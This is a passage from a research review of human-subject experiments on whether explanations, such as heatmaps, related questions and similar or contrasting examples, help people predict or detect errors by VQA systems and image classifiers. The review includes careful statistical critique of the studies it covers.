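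Games without explanations would also have a win rate of 60 percent. Sorting games by explanation quality would make correct explanations seem to raise the win rate by 12 points and incorrect ones seem to lower it by 12, although neither had any effect.

Ray and colleagues checked one possible cause of such a pattern and found that the distractors were about equally similar to the secret image whether players rated the explanations as excellent or confusing. But the system may still handle some secret images much better than others, which a comparison of image similarity would not show. Also, a player who has nearly worked out the answer may rate any explanation as helpful.

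Requiring at least one correct explanation also favours longer games. If each explanation had a 30 percent chance of being correct, a one-question game would meet the requirement 30 percent of the time and a four-question game 76 percent of the time. Players in longer games also have more answers to work with. The requirement could therefore account for some of the benefit when answers were mostly wrong, because it did not apply to games without explanations.

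The number of comparisons is another reason for caution. Two five-step quality ratings, applied to three types of explanation and to all three together, give 40 subsets of games, and sorting by whether the answers were correct adds more. A p-value of 0.013 would be strong evidence for a single comparison chosen in advance, but it is weaker evidence when the analysis includes so many comparisons.

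In a fairer test, the program would generate explanations for every game, but researchers would hide them from players in randomly chosen games. Other workers could rate all the explanations, and researchers could then compare games with equally good explanations. Alternatively, researchers could replace some related answers with wrong ones in randomly chosen games and measure the harm directly.

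### Guessing an image and judging an answer

The game differs from ordinary use of a VQA system in ways that affect what the win rates mean. A user normally has one photograph and one answer, and must decide whether to accept the answer. The player only has to pick the right photograph from several, knowing that it is among them.

As a result, players can win while believing a wrong answer. Suppose the secret image shows an orange hydrant, which the system calls "red", and none of the other images contains a hydrant. The player will choose the right image and may never question the colour. A player who doubts "red" can still lose if the other images also show orange hydrants and later answers don't distinguish the secret image from them. Ray and colleagues did not separately report how often players accepted right and wrong answers, so their results do not show whether related questions reduced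 overreliance.

Follow-up questions also matter. In the toilet round, the related answers gave the player a reason to ask about a sink, and that question helped identify the image. Users of current vision-language models can also ask follow-up questions, so they might benefit in the same way. But a follow-up question about a single photograph can leave the user with two conflicting answers and no other images to test them against.

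Ray and colleagues suggest that explanations could help a rescue worker who listens to a system's answers because they are too busy to watch a video feed. The worker's situation is harder than the player's because they would have to act on an answer, such as that there is a person in a building, without seeing the scene or comparing it with four others. Related answers that contradict the first one could still help the worker notice a mistake, but the experiment did not test that.

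The game more closely resembles searching a photo collection by asking questions, where knowing how the system misreads pictures is useful in itself. For example, it helped one player realise that "toilet" might mean a bathtub.

### Later studies

No independent replication of the game appears to have been published. Ray, Yao and colleagues (2018) presented the same game in a workshop paper, *Evaluating Visual-Semantic Explanations using a Collaborative Image Guessing Game*, the year before the full paper, so it is not a separate confirmation. No later study seems to have tried the game with a current vision-language model, which would answer better and leave fewer mistakes to catch.

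A later paper by members of the same team, *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (Alipour, Schulze and colleagues, 2020), used neither the game nor related questions. It still alternated blocks with and without explanations, but asked 90 participants to predict whether the system would answer a question correctly. The explanations included heatmaps, written descriptions and diagrams of the objects in the scene.

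Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, asked users to rank four types of question by how well the system handled them, and used only heatmaps as explanations. The ranking measures whether users learn a system's general strengths and weaknesses, such as being better at naming actions than at counting. A user could rank the types perfectly and still not know which of the system's counts were wrong.

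Ray, who led the work on the game, later worked on explaining errors directly. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021), Ray, Cogswell and colleagues observed that heatmaps often mislead users by marking the relevant part of the picture even when the answer is wrong. They proposed a second map marking where the system is likely to make a mistake, and tested it by asking users to predict whether the system was correct.

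## Experiments on predicting whether a system will answer correctly

Correctness prediction is a more direct test than the image-guessing game. A participant sees a photograph and a question, and predicts whether the system will answer correctly. People get better at this after seeing how the system handled earlier cases, but the improvement may not extend to its mistakes. In an experiment with retrieved counter-example images, users became much better at predicting when the system would be right, but not when it would be wrong.

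### Learning from 50 past answers

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, recruited 280 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave each 100 photographs. The system was a classifier with 1,000 possible answers. Some workers predicted whether it would answer correctly without seeing its answer, because they could have checked that against the photograph. Others predicted the exact answer it would give, right or wrong.

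Workers trained on the first 50 photographs and were tested on the last 50. During training, the workers who got feedback learned after each prediction whether the system had been right or, in the other task, what it had answered. Nobody received feedback during the test.

| Accuracy in the test (%) | Correctness | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always "correct", or always the system's commonest answer | 58.29 | 13.4 |
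| The system's commonest answer to each question | – | 31.43 |
| Workers without feedback | 62.66 | 21.27 |
| Workers with feedback | 75.75 | 51.11 |

Feedback made workers 13.09 points more accurate at predicting whether the system would answer correctly, and almost 30 points more accurate at predicting its exact answer. They learned, for example, that the system usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed, answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" instead of clock times, and counted people from a rough impression of the scene.

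Untrained people expect too much of such a system. In an earlier and longer version of the study, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, asked 88 workers to predict its success on 1,000 image-question pairs without any training. They predicted success 75.46 percent of the time, but the system was right only 61.52 percent of the time. The workers' normalised accuracy was 54.24 percent. This is the average of their accuracy on the two kinds of case,

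N = (a_right + a_wrong) / 2,

where a_right is the share of the system's right answers that people predicted and a_wrong is the share of its wrong answers that they predicted. Someone who always predicts success scores 50 percent. Together, the published figures imply that untrained workers foresaw about 79 percent of the right answers but only 30 percent of the wrong ones.

### One question per worker

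Each of the 280 workers saw only one question throughout, such as "What color is the umbrella?", so their training cases were closely related examples with known outcomes. This is quite different from retrieving similar examples for one answer. The workers saw the system's results on 50 randomly chosen photographs, so its successes and failures appeared in roughly their natural proportions. The experiment supports showing users a system's track record on a type of question, which requires someone to have checked its earlier answers.

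Keeping to one question also gave workers a way to improve without studying the photographs. Suppose a system is right 90 percent of the time on one question and 30 percent on another. A worker who always predicted success would average 60 percent, while one who learned only to predict success on the first question and failure on the second would average 80 percent.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues do not report this baseline for correctness prediction, so it is unclear how much of the 13.09 points came from learning which photographs lead to wrong answers. They do report the equivalent baseline for predicting exact answers, 31.43 percent, and workers with feedback beat it by nearly 20 points. Those workers had evidently learned how the system responds to different pictures. However, the study does not separate the system's right and wrong answers, so it does not show whether feedback helped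 people predict mistakes in particular.

The averages also come from few people. The 2017 version, which reports the same results, counts 28 workers across the two tasks, with and without feedback. That suggests seven workers per average, one for each question, although the wording could mean fourteen. One careless worker could move an average over seven people by several points. The size of the gain in correctness prediction is therefore uncertain, but the gain of almost 30 points on exact answers is hard to attribute to luck.

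### Confidence bars, heatmaps and montages

Some workers also saw one of three explanations: bars showing the system's confidence in its top five answers (but not the answers themselves), an attention heatmap over the picture and the words of the question, or a heatmap calculated from the model's gradients. None made a significant difference to either task, whether workers saw the explanation with feedback, without feedback, or only during training.

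The bars may have failed because they contained little information. A program that used the same five confidence values predicted whether the system would answer correctly with 61.43 percent accuracy, only three points better than always predicting success. A program that used the confidence values for all 1,000 answers reached 81 percent.

The gradient heatmaps were more informative. A program that combined them with the question reached 73.14 percent, compared with 65 percent for one that used the question and ordinary image features. But the programs learned from about 81,000 examples, while the workers had 50. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

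With so few workers in each setting, a true benefit of about five points could have gone unnoticed. Heatmaps did seem to help in the study by Alipour and colleagues in which users ranked four types of question by how well a system handled them. Each group of ten users saw 100 of a system's answers before ranking. Without heatmaps, their rankings had a correlation of 0.76 with the true ranking for one system and 0.61 for the other. With heatmaps, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.92, and only the second improvement was clearly significant. The true ranking was the same for both systems, so the 0.61 may partly reflect a weak comparison group.

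In another test in the 2017 study, Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained some workers on single photographs and others on montages of 4 to 16 photographs for which the system had given the same answer to the same question. The workers had to guess the system's answer. During training, they guessed correctly 68.7 percent of the time with montages and 49.3 percent with single photographs. But when they then had to predict answers for single photographs, those trained on montages scored 41.6 percent and those trained on single photographs scored 51.1 percent. The researchers suggest that looking for what the pictures had in common distracted workers from the details of each one. An interface that shows several similar examples with the same answer together could have the same effect, making the system look more predictable than it is.

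### A gain only where the system was wrong

In the 2020 experiment with several kinds of explanation, Alipour and colleagues divided 90 participants equally into six groups, who completed 10,513 trials. After each prediction, participants saw the correct answer and the system's top five answers, so even the control group could learn from the system's past answers.

The other five groups saw explanations in alternating blocks of trials:

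- a heatmap over image regions;
- a heatmap that users could redraw to see whether the answer changed;
- a heatmap over whole objects;
- boxes around objects, a diagram of how the objects relate, and a written description;
- all of these together.

Related questions and similar examples were not among them. The boxes, diagrams and descriptions also drew on labels that people had written for each photograph in the Visual Genome dataset. The system's attention only determined which labels to show. A user's own photograph would have no such labels, so the system would have to produce them and might get them wrong.

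Prediction accuracy was higher overall in the groups with explanations (p = 0.0001). The difference was significant when the system was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061). As in the image-guessing game, trials by the same person are not independent, so these p-values are probably too low. The control group averaged 275 trials per person, while the group with all the explanations averaged 56. If two trials by the same person had a correlation of even 0.02, the control group's 4,124 trials would provide about as much information as 640 independent trials.

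### Could suspicion explain it?

Explanations might only make people more suspicious of the system. Someone who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and predicts failure 30 percent of the time will correctly predict 30 percent of the errors. If she starts predicting failure half the time, she will correctly predict 50 percent of them, but her accuracy on right answers will fall from 70 to 50 percent. Her normalised accuracy stays at 50 percent because she still cannot tell which answers are wrong.

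Alipour and colleagues do not analyse how often each group predicted failure, so they do not rule this out. The rise in overall accuracy counts against it, because indiscriminately predicting more failures lowers overall accuracy when the system is right more than half the time. But a person who can already spot some errors, and is too optimistic, can improve just by predicting failure more often.

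When the system was wrong, participants who rated an explanation as more helpful made worse predictions. A convincing explanation apparently led them to expect a correct answer, which suggests they were not generally suspicious of the system.

The 2021 study of error maps by Ray and colleagues allows a better check because it reports both kinds of accuracy. It combined error maps, which mark where the system is likely to go wrong, with two improved heatmaps. One heatmap came from the part of the model whose attention best distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and the other from a network trained to imitate where people look. The last column is calculated from the other two.

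| Explanation | Accuracy when system right (%) | Accuracy when system wrong (%) | Normalised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.02 | 49.31 | 56.7 |
| Ordinary heatmap | 63.16 | 49.56 | 56.4 |
| Selected heatmap and error map | 59.53 | 60.42 | 60.0 |
| Human-like heatmap and error map | 65.21 | 55.06 | 60.1 |

With the selected heatmap, users correctly predicted 11 points more of the system's errors but 4.5 points fewer of its right answers, so part of the gain on errors seems to come from users expecting the system to be wrong more often. That tendency alone cannot explain the results with the human-like heatmap, where users improved by 5.8 points on errors and 1.2 points on right answers. The two combinations have almost the same normalised accuracy, so reporting only the gain on errors would make the first look about twice as good.

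Written explanations can have the opposite effect and make people too trusting. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) secretly gave VQA systems some photographs in greyscale while 160 participants saw them in colour. They chose cases in which each system was right with the colour image and wrong with the grey one. Half of the participants saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the systems' written explanations. One system given a greyscale photograph justified its answer by saying that the trees were green. The explanations generally raised participants' ratings of the systems' competence, whether or not the systems performed well.

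### Counter-example images, real and edited

Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits*, tested retrieved counter-example images with users. Users also saw the system's answer for each image, which Goyal and colleagues had left to future work. Each round had three steps:

1. The user saw a photograph, a question and the system's answer.
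2. Depending on the group, the user saw two examples with the system's answers, or none.
3. The user saw a new photograph and predicted whether the system would answer the same question correctly.

One group saw real photographs from VQA v2 that suited the question but had a different correct answer. Two groups saw copies of the original photograph in which a program had erased an object and filled the gap with background. For one group, the erased object was in the area that mattered most to the question, and for the other, it was in the area that mattered least. The program located these areas using either records of where people had looked or the model's own attention. A fourth group saw two random image-question pairs.

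The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures. It gives the share of cases in which users would predict success if the system were right half the time.

| Examples shown | Accuracy when system right (%) | Accuracy when system wrong (%) | Normalised (%) | Predicted success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.42 | 45.60 | 58.01 | 62.4 |
| Random pairs | 78.26 | 46.30 | 62.28 | 66.0 |
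| Edited, from human attention | 73.14 | 54.48 | 63.81 | 59.3 |
| Edited, from model attention | 77.16 | 42.81 | 59.98 | 67.2 |
| Retrieved counter-examples | 85.88 | 43.84 | 64.86 | 71.0 |

Users shown retrieved counter-examples had the highest normalised accuracy, but their whole gain over users shown no examples came from cases where the system was right. When the system was wrong, they did slightly worse, though the difference could easily be due to chance. This is the reverse of the suspicion pattern, since the examples made users more trusting. The extra trust was mostly justified because it did not noticeably increase the share of errors they missed.

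Suppose the system answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. At these rates, users without examples would make 605 correct predictions and foresee 182 of the 400 errors. Users with retrieved counter-examples would make 691 correct predictions but foresee only 175 errors. Users with edits based on human attention would make 657 correct predictions and foresee 218 errors.

An example in the study suggests why edited photographs might reveal more than retrieved ones. When asked what sport was being played, the system correctly answered "tennis" for the original photograph and "baseball" for a real baseball photograph, which suggests that it can tell sports apart. But it also answered "baseball" after the program erased part of the tennis photograph, which suggests that its understanding of the scene was weak. A retrieved photograph of a typical baseball game may simply give the system another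 easy question.

The ranking of the methods is less certain than Alipour and colleagues imply. They report no significance tests for this table. Retrieved counter-examples beat random pairs by 2.6 points of normalised accuracy, with a margin of error of about 2.2 if predictions are treated as independent. Edits based on human attention beat random pairs by 1.5 points, with a margin of about 1.7 on the same assumption. Both margins are wider in practice because each user made 20 predictions. The evidence that edits help more than no examples when the system is wrong is much stronger, with a difference of 8.9 points and a margin of about 2.7.

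The group with retrieved counter-examples also seems to have had a different mix of test cases. The system was right in 64 percent of that group's trials, compared with 52 to 53 percent in the other groups. If those photographs were easier for the system, people may also have found it easier to predict its success. Normalised accuracy corrects for the number of right and wrong answers but not for how easy they are to predict.

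The edits that most helped users predict errors relied on records of human attention, which would not exist for a user's new photograph. When the program used the model's attention instead, users correctly predicted fewer errors than with no examples. If the model's attention is on the wrong part of an image, the program may edit that part and leave the important object unchanged.

### Checking the claims of vision-language models

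All these experiments used classifiers or small models built for VQA. A recent experiment by He and colleagues used vision-language models and had a similar purpose, but it gave participants quality scores for written explanations rather than examples of the model's behavior on other cases.

One of the scores nevertheless resembles an automatic version of related questions. A program turns the model's explanation into yes/no questions about details that should be visible in the image. Another model, usually GPT-4o, looks at the image and answers them. The score is

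S = (number of "yes" answers) / (number of questions).

If an explanation mentions a clock and short shadows, the program might check whether there is a clock and whether the shadows are short. Unlike with an ordinary set of re-answered questions, a separate model can do this checking, which makes it less likely to repeat the original model's mistake, unless GPT-4o is checking its own explanation.

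On its own, this score reduced overreliance by about 2 to 4 points. Multiplying it by a second score, which measures whether the explanation favours the chosen answer over the alternatives, reduced overreliance by 15.4 points. The combined score also lowered the rate of rejecting right answers by 5.3 points. If participants had just become more suspicious, they would have rejected more right answers, so they must have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

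Participants did somewhat better still when they saw which details the second model had and had not confirmed, instead of only the first score. This suggests that individual questions and answers can be more useful than a summary of them, at least when a separate model supplies the answers. However, the accuracy figures exclude cases in which participants chose "unsure", so some of the improvement could come from participants declining to judge difficult cases.

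## Similar examples in image classification when the classifier is wrong

Researchers have tested recorded examples with users far more often in image classification than in VQA, and the results conflict. When people saw similar examples from the class a classifier had predicted, its mistakes seemed slightly more acceptable to them. These examples also made people worse at judging labels for dog breeds, but not for everyday objects. When people instead saw one example from each of several likely classes, they rejected more than twice as many wrong labels, but also more correct ones.

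### What carries over to VQA

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "6" or "Caspian tern". An explanation by example usually shows the training images closest to the picture in the classifier's embedding, and the user compares them with the picture to decide whether to accept the label. Someone who sees a VQA answer next to a recorded example has to make the same kind of comparison, so a tendency to overlook differences between similar pictures should affect both tasks.

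The tasks differ in other ways. A classifier receives no question, so any picture of the same kind of thing is relevant. In VQA, a photograph of a similar street doesn't help with a question about a hydrant unless it shows one. Each picture in these classification datasets also has a single correct label, while the correct answer for a VQA photograph depends on the question. A classifier scores every label on its list, so a program can easily find the next-highest-scoring labels and show examples of those too. A vision-language model that writes free text has no such list. The classification results are therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect in VQA than for its size.

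### Errors that look less wrong

*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) reports two experiments with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Participants saw a digit and the label that a neural network had given it, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the label was correct. One group also saw the three nearest training images with their labels. The control group saw three unrelated digits with labels, so that both groups had the same amount on screen.

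In the first experiment, with 165 people, those who saw the neighbours gave wrong labels an average rating of 1.82, and the control group gave them 1.62. In the second, with 184 people, the averages were 1.40 and 1.24. Both differences are statistically significant, at about 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. The neighbours had no significant effect on ratings of right labels. Ford and colleagues were following up an earlier experiment by Kenny, Quinn and Keane, which had the same result when people judged 24 right labels and 6 wrong ones.

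The ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale, so people still recognised most of the mistakes. The participants could already read digits and didn't need the neighbours to tell a 6 from a 0. The experiments show that examples can make an error look less wrong, but not that people accepted the error as correct.

Ford and colleagues suggest a reason. In one case, the network labelled a 6 as "0", and the neighbours were training images labelled "0" that looked like 6s. The user can see that the network treated similar shapes alike, consistent with what it had learned. This makes the mistake understandable and perhaps makes the label seem more correct. The orange cones that seemed to confirm a wrong answer about green ones could affect a VQA user in the same way.

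This explanation is plausible but untested. If people thought the network was applying a pattern consistently, they should also have rated its errors as more reasonable. But the neighbours had no clear effect on how reasonable participants rated wrong labels in either experiment. Ford and colleagues suspect that people understood "reasonable" in different ways. No group saw the digit without other images, so it is also possible that the unrelated digits in the control condition made the errors look worse, rather than the neighbours making them look better.

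The number of errors that people saw had a larger effect than the neighbours did. In the first experiment, wrong labels received an average rating of 1.23 when 3 percent of the labels were wrong and 1.93 when 30 percent were. But 3 percent of the 30 labels is a single error, so the 1.23 average may be low only because that error was obvious. People trusted the system less when it made more mistakes, and the neighbours did not restore that trust. A survey about trust would therefore have missed the effect of the neighbours on individual errors.

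Neighbours can also change what people think is in the picture. *Won't you see my neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) asked 149 people whether photographs were related to baseball. In the first of three blocks, nobody saw neighbours. In the other two, one group saw the four images the classifier rated most similar, many of them from the opposite class. That group's accuracy at labelling the photographs fell from 98.9 percent in the first block to 92.4 and 93.4 percent in the next two, while the control group's stayed at about 98 percent. For one photograph, only 56 percent of people who saw neighbours gave the right label, compared with 99 percent of the control group.

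This is a more serious problem than a small rise in ratings. A user checks the system mainly against her own view of the picture, and here a set of similar images made that check less reliable. The effect came from images that the classifier treated as similar, whether or not they shared the photograph's true label.

### Familiar and unfamiliar classes

People are more likely to miss a classifier's errors when they don't know the classes. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed 96 English speakers the familiar digits of MNIST and the digits of Kannada, a language of southern India. Before each part, participants saw an average image of every digit with its name. They then judged 12 right and 9 wrong labels, each shown with three nearest neighbours.

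Ford and Keane counted a rating of 4 or 5 as acceptance and a rating of 1 or 2 as rejection. Participants rejected 77 percent of the wrong labels in the familiar script but only 43 percent in the unfamiliar one, Kannada. They accepted almost all the right labels in the familiar script and 90 percent in Kannada. The average rating for a wrong Kannada label was 3.15, slightly on the "agree" side of the midpoint.

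Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not help people find errors in the unfamiliar script. Their experiment cannot show this, because everyone saw examples with every label, and people might have rejected more or fewer than 43 percent of the errors without them. The experiment does show that helpfulness ratings are a poor guide to how well users find errors. People rated the examples beside wrong labels as slightly more helpful for the unfamiliar script (3.71 out of 5) than for the familiar one (3.49), although they missed far more errors in the unfamiliar script.

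In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people without special expertise photographs either of everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, or of dogs from 120 breeds. Everyone saw the classifier's label and confidence, and had to say whether the label was right. Most participants also saw either a heatmap or the three nearest training images from the predicted class, while the rest saw neither.

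| Shown besides the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Accuracy on dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Heatmap from the model's gradients | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Heatmap from altering parts of the image | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Heatmap of the most conspicuous object | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08 | 57.20 |

Neighbours gave the best result on ImageNet. They were significantly better than the gradient heatmap and the heatmap of the most conspicuous object, but Nguyen and colleagues report no significant advantage over showing no explanation. On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with neighbours than with no explanation. The same method of choosing examples therefore seems to have helped with familiar objects and reduced accuracy on breeds that most people cannot tell apart.

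Before each question, every participant saw three random training images of the predicted class, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly with high confidence. Even the participants who saw "nothing more" had therefore already seen examples. The experiment tested whether adding the closest members of the class to a few ordinary ones helps, and it did not help for dogs.

The mix of test cases matters too. About two-thirds of the labels were wrong, including many for photographs with tiny alterations designed to fool the classifier. If a participant accepts a share *a* of the labels, without being able to tell right from wrong, her accuracy is

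accuracy = a/3 + 2(1 − a)/3 = 2/3 − a/3.

Rejecting every label would score 67 percent, better than any group did on dog breeds. If neighbours only made people more trusting, accepting about 14 percentage points more of the labels would explain the whole 4.5-point drop in accuracy. With a classifier that is usually right, the same extra trust would have raised their accuracy. The overall scores do not separate right labels from wrong ones, so they don't show whether neighbours made people more trusting or less able to tell breeds apart.

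Evidence from bird classification suggests that trust is at least part of the problem. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment from *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022) in which people accepted 81.5 percent of wrong bird labels when they saw examples of the predicted species. The 2022 paper also includes ImageNet photographs for which users accepted a wrong label, and attributes some of these cases to confusing examples and others to poor labels in the dataset. The classifier may therefore have been right in some of the cases counted as mistakes.

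### One neighbour from each likely class

A search within the predicted class returns only examples with the predicted label, even when that label is wrong. Searching for related questions with the system's answer in the query is similar, but doesn't guarantee that the results share that answer. If a program labels an elegant tern as a Caspian tern, the user will see the Caspian terns that look most like her bird. She won't see an elegant tern, although one might match better.

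One way to avoid this is to search outside the predicted class. Poché and colleagues trace example-based contrast back to the "nearest unlike neighbour", which is the closest stored image that gets a different prediction:

x* = arg min d(x, x′), over all x′ with h(x′) ≠ h(x),

where h(x) is the model's prediction for x. Nguyen and colleagues go further in the bird study. Their method finds the classes that the classifier considers most likely and shows the nearest neighbour from each of them. The predicted class supplies one picture and its rivals supply the rest.

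They tested this on 60 people from their university, none of them bird experts. Each person judged 30 labels, about half of them wrong, and saw five examples per label. For 33 people, all five examples came from the predicted species, and for the other 27, one came from each of the five most likely species. The last column of the table averages the other two.

| Examples shown | Right labels accepted (%) | Wrong labels rejected (%) | Normalised accuracy (%) |
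|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted species | 90.99 | 22.28 | 56.6 |
| One from each of five species | 79.78 | 49.31 | 64.5 |

People accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong labels when they saw examples from one species, and about half when they saw examples from five. But with five species, they also rejected 11 percentage points more of the right labels. Both differences are too large to be due to chance, even allowing for a moderate correlation between judgements by the same person.

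The gain on wrong labels probably depends on the right species being among the five shown. It likely was, since the classifier that Nguyen and colleagues started from ranked the right species in its top ten for 98.63 percent of the test images. Users could often see a better match when the classifier's first choice was wrong, but the four other birds looked very similar and sometimes made users doubt a correct label.

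### Better judgement or more caution?

The people who saw five species were more cautious, so they would have rejected more errors even if they were no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. A standard model from the study of perception can separate the two effects. Suppose that each label gives the user an impression of how well it fits, that these impressions follow a bell curve for right labels and another of the same width for wrong ones, and that she accepts a label when the impression is above some threshold. Her ability to tell the two apart is

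d′ = z(share of right labels accepted) − z(share of wrong labels accepted),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the bird study, d′ was about 0.58 with one species and 0.82 with five.

If people with a d′ of 0.58 had only become more cautious, raising their threshold until they accepted 79.78 percent of right labels, they would have rejected about 40 percent of the wrong ones. People who saw five species rejected 49 percent. On this model, roughly two-thirds of the 27-point gain came from caution and one-third from better judgement. The split depends on the shape of the curves, but judgement probably did improve somewhat.

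Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues chose equal numbers of right and wrong labels for their experiment, but the system was right for 88.59 percent of all test images. The table below applies the rates from the experiment to 1,000 ordinary cases. It assumes that people would behave the same way if they saw fewer errors, which may not be true.

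| For 1,000 labels | Right labels rejected | Wrong labels accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts everything | 0 | 114 | 886 |
| Five examples from one species | 80 | 89 | 832 |
| One example from each of five species | 179 | 58 | 763 |

If users saw five species instead of one, they would catch 31 more errors but also reject 99 more correct labels. This is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong label is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a correct one. If both mistakes are equally bad, showing five species leads to more correct decisions than showing one only when the classifier is right less than about 71 percent of the time. The published gain in accuracy, from 54.55 to 64.58 percent, comes from a test in which half the labels were wrong.

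Nguyen and colleagues also had no group without examples, so their experiment compares two kinds of example but does not show whether either is better than none.

### Typical examples instead of close ones

An experiment with unfamiliar digits suggests that it matters which same-class examples a program shows, so their label may not be the only reason they mislead people. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) again used the Kannada script, this time with 98 people. One group saw the three training images from the predicted class that were closest to the digit in question, and the other saw three that were typical of the class.

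To choose the typical ones, the program first makes an average image P of the class by taking the median of each pixel over all its training images. It then identifies the parts of the image that matter most to the network's predictions for that class. Each training image N gets a score,

L = Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²,

where Mᵢ is a mask that keeps one important part and blanks out the rest, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The program shows the three images with the lowest scores. The digit that the user is judging does not appear in the formula. If the program ranks every image in the class, it will therefore show the same three for each digit that gets the same label.

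| | Close examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of wrong labels (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Average rating of right labels (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Labels judged correctly (%) | 65 | 70 |
| Labels misjudged (%) | 21 | 17 |
| Seconds per label | 15.68 | 12.93 |

People who saw typical examples rated wrong labels about 0.6 standard deviations lower and right labels almost the same. The effect of example type differed significantly between wrong and right labels (p = 0.003). This is a better result than the bird study's, since people caught more errors without becoming noticeably more suspicious of right labels. Half of the 36 labels were wrong, so if the gain came entirely from those, people caught about 10 percentage points more of them.

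When a classifier is wrong, the examples of the predicted class that are closest to the input are the most likely to hide the mistake. Suppose the network reads a badly written 6 as "0". A search for close examples picks the few zeros, out of thousands, that look like a 6, and the user never learns how unusual they are. Three ordinary zeros would make the mismatch obvious. This may also explain why, for dog breeds, people did better with a few random examples of the predicted breed than when they also saw the closest ones.

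So the one-class explanation is incomplete. Examples from the predicted class always have the predicted label, but they can still look wrong next to the user's picture. People can use this mismatch if they can see it and the search for similar examples has not removed it. With ImageNet, where most people know what the objects look like, even the closest examples differed enough from the user's picture to be useful.

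Ford and Keane tested only one dataset, of clean, centred digits. Averaging pixels works there because every 6 has roughly the same shape and position. The average of a thousand photographs of hydrants would be a blur, so a VQA system would need another way to find typical examples. As in the bird study, nobody judged labels without examples. People who saw typical examples did not rate them as more helpful, or trust the system more, than people who saw close ones.

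### Explanations made of generated pictures

Another study, *CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024), seems to show that examples can reduce overreliance even when they all support a wrong label. Participants had to identify five species of wild bee. The examples were pictures of visible traits, such as fuzzy orange or smooth, shiny dark brown, made with an image generator rather than taken from the training images. For each photograph, the program found which sets of generated pictures were closest to it in the classifier's embedding. Users then learned which traits the classifier had supposedly used to choose its label.

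Each person identified ten bees, and the classifier's suggestion was wrong for two of them. Chiaburu and colleagues chose errors for which the explanation matched the wrong species, so this is a demanding test. People who saw only the suggestion agreed with 29.27 percent of the wrong suggestions, while people who also saw explanations agreed with 23.53 percent.

With 41 people in the first group and 34 in the second, those percentages correspond to 24 out of 82 and 16 out of 68. Four more agreements in the second group would have removed the difference. Treating the judgements as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 8 points more agreement when explanations were shown to 20 points less. Chiaburu and colleagues say the result demonstrates that explanations help users identify wrong predictions, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

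The explanations showed little sign of an overall benefit either. Excluding anyone who got fewer than four right, people with explanations identified 8.24 bees correctly on average, and people without them identified 8.05. The idea behind the method is still useful for VQA, because users know what to compare when a trait is named. For example, a person can look for "fuzzy orange" on a bee without knowing any species.

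### Neighbours from any class

Glasgow and colleagues did not restrict the neighbours to any class. Their main task also differed from the others because participants predicted whether the classifier would label a photograph as baseball, and only then saw the label it gave. The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs in each block.

| Correct predictions out of 20 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
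|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw neighbours | 12.0 | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Saw neighbours in blocks 2 and 3 | 12.3 | 13.9 | 14.3 |
| Always predicting the right label | 14 | 14 | 14 |

People shown neighbours scored significantly higher than people without them in both later blocks, and the advantage reached 1.5 photographs in the last one. But someone who could recognise baseball and always expected the classifier to be right would have scored 14. People shown neighbours did only slightly better than that, and people without them did worse because they expected mistakes in the wrong places.

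Participants evidently used the neighbours to guess the classifier's label. For example, if a photograph of a football match has four baseball photographs as its neighbours, the user may well predict that the classifier will label it "baseball". If she trusts her own eyes, she will also know that this label is wrong. Glasgow and colleagues found that neighbours helped most when more of them belonged to the class the classifier chose. When few of them did, people performed worse than the control group.

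The researchers deliberately chose many photographs with neighbours from the opposite class, so both effects may be stronger than they would be with random photographs. They did not report separate results for the classifier's right and wrong labels, so it is unclear whether the neighbours helped people predict its errors or stopped them from expecting errors when it was right.

Similar examples have also helped people in tasks other than image classification. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises two experiments by Chen and colleagues, one with tabular data and one with text, in which examples were the only type of explanation that improved people's overall performance. The paper itself uses a newer method, replacing human participants with multimodal models. On the text task, the models were too accurate without advice to be good substitutes for people who rely on it.

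### Showing rival answers in VQA

The design from the bird study could work for a VQA classifier with a fixed list of answers. For "What color is the fire hydrant?", a program could take the five answers the classifier ranks highest and find a recorded example for each. The user would see a red hydrant, an orange one, a yellow one and so on, and could look for the one that best matches her photograph.

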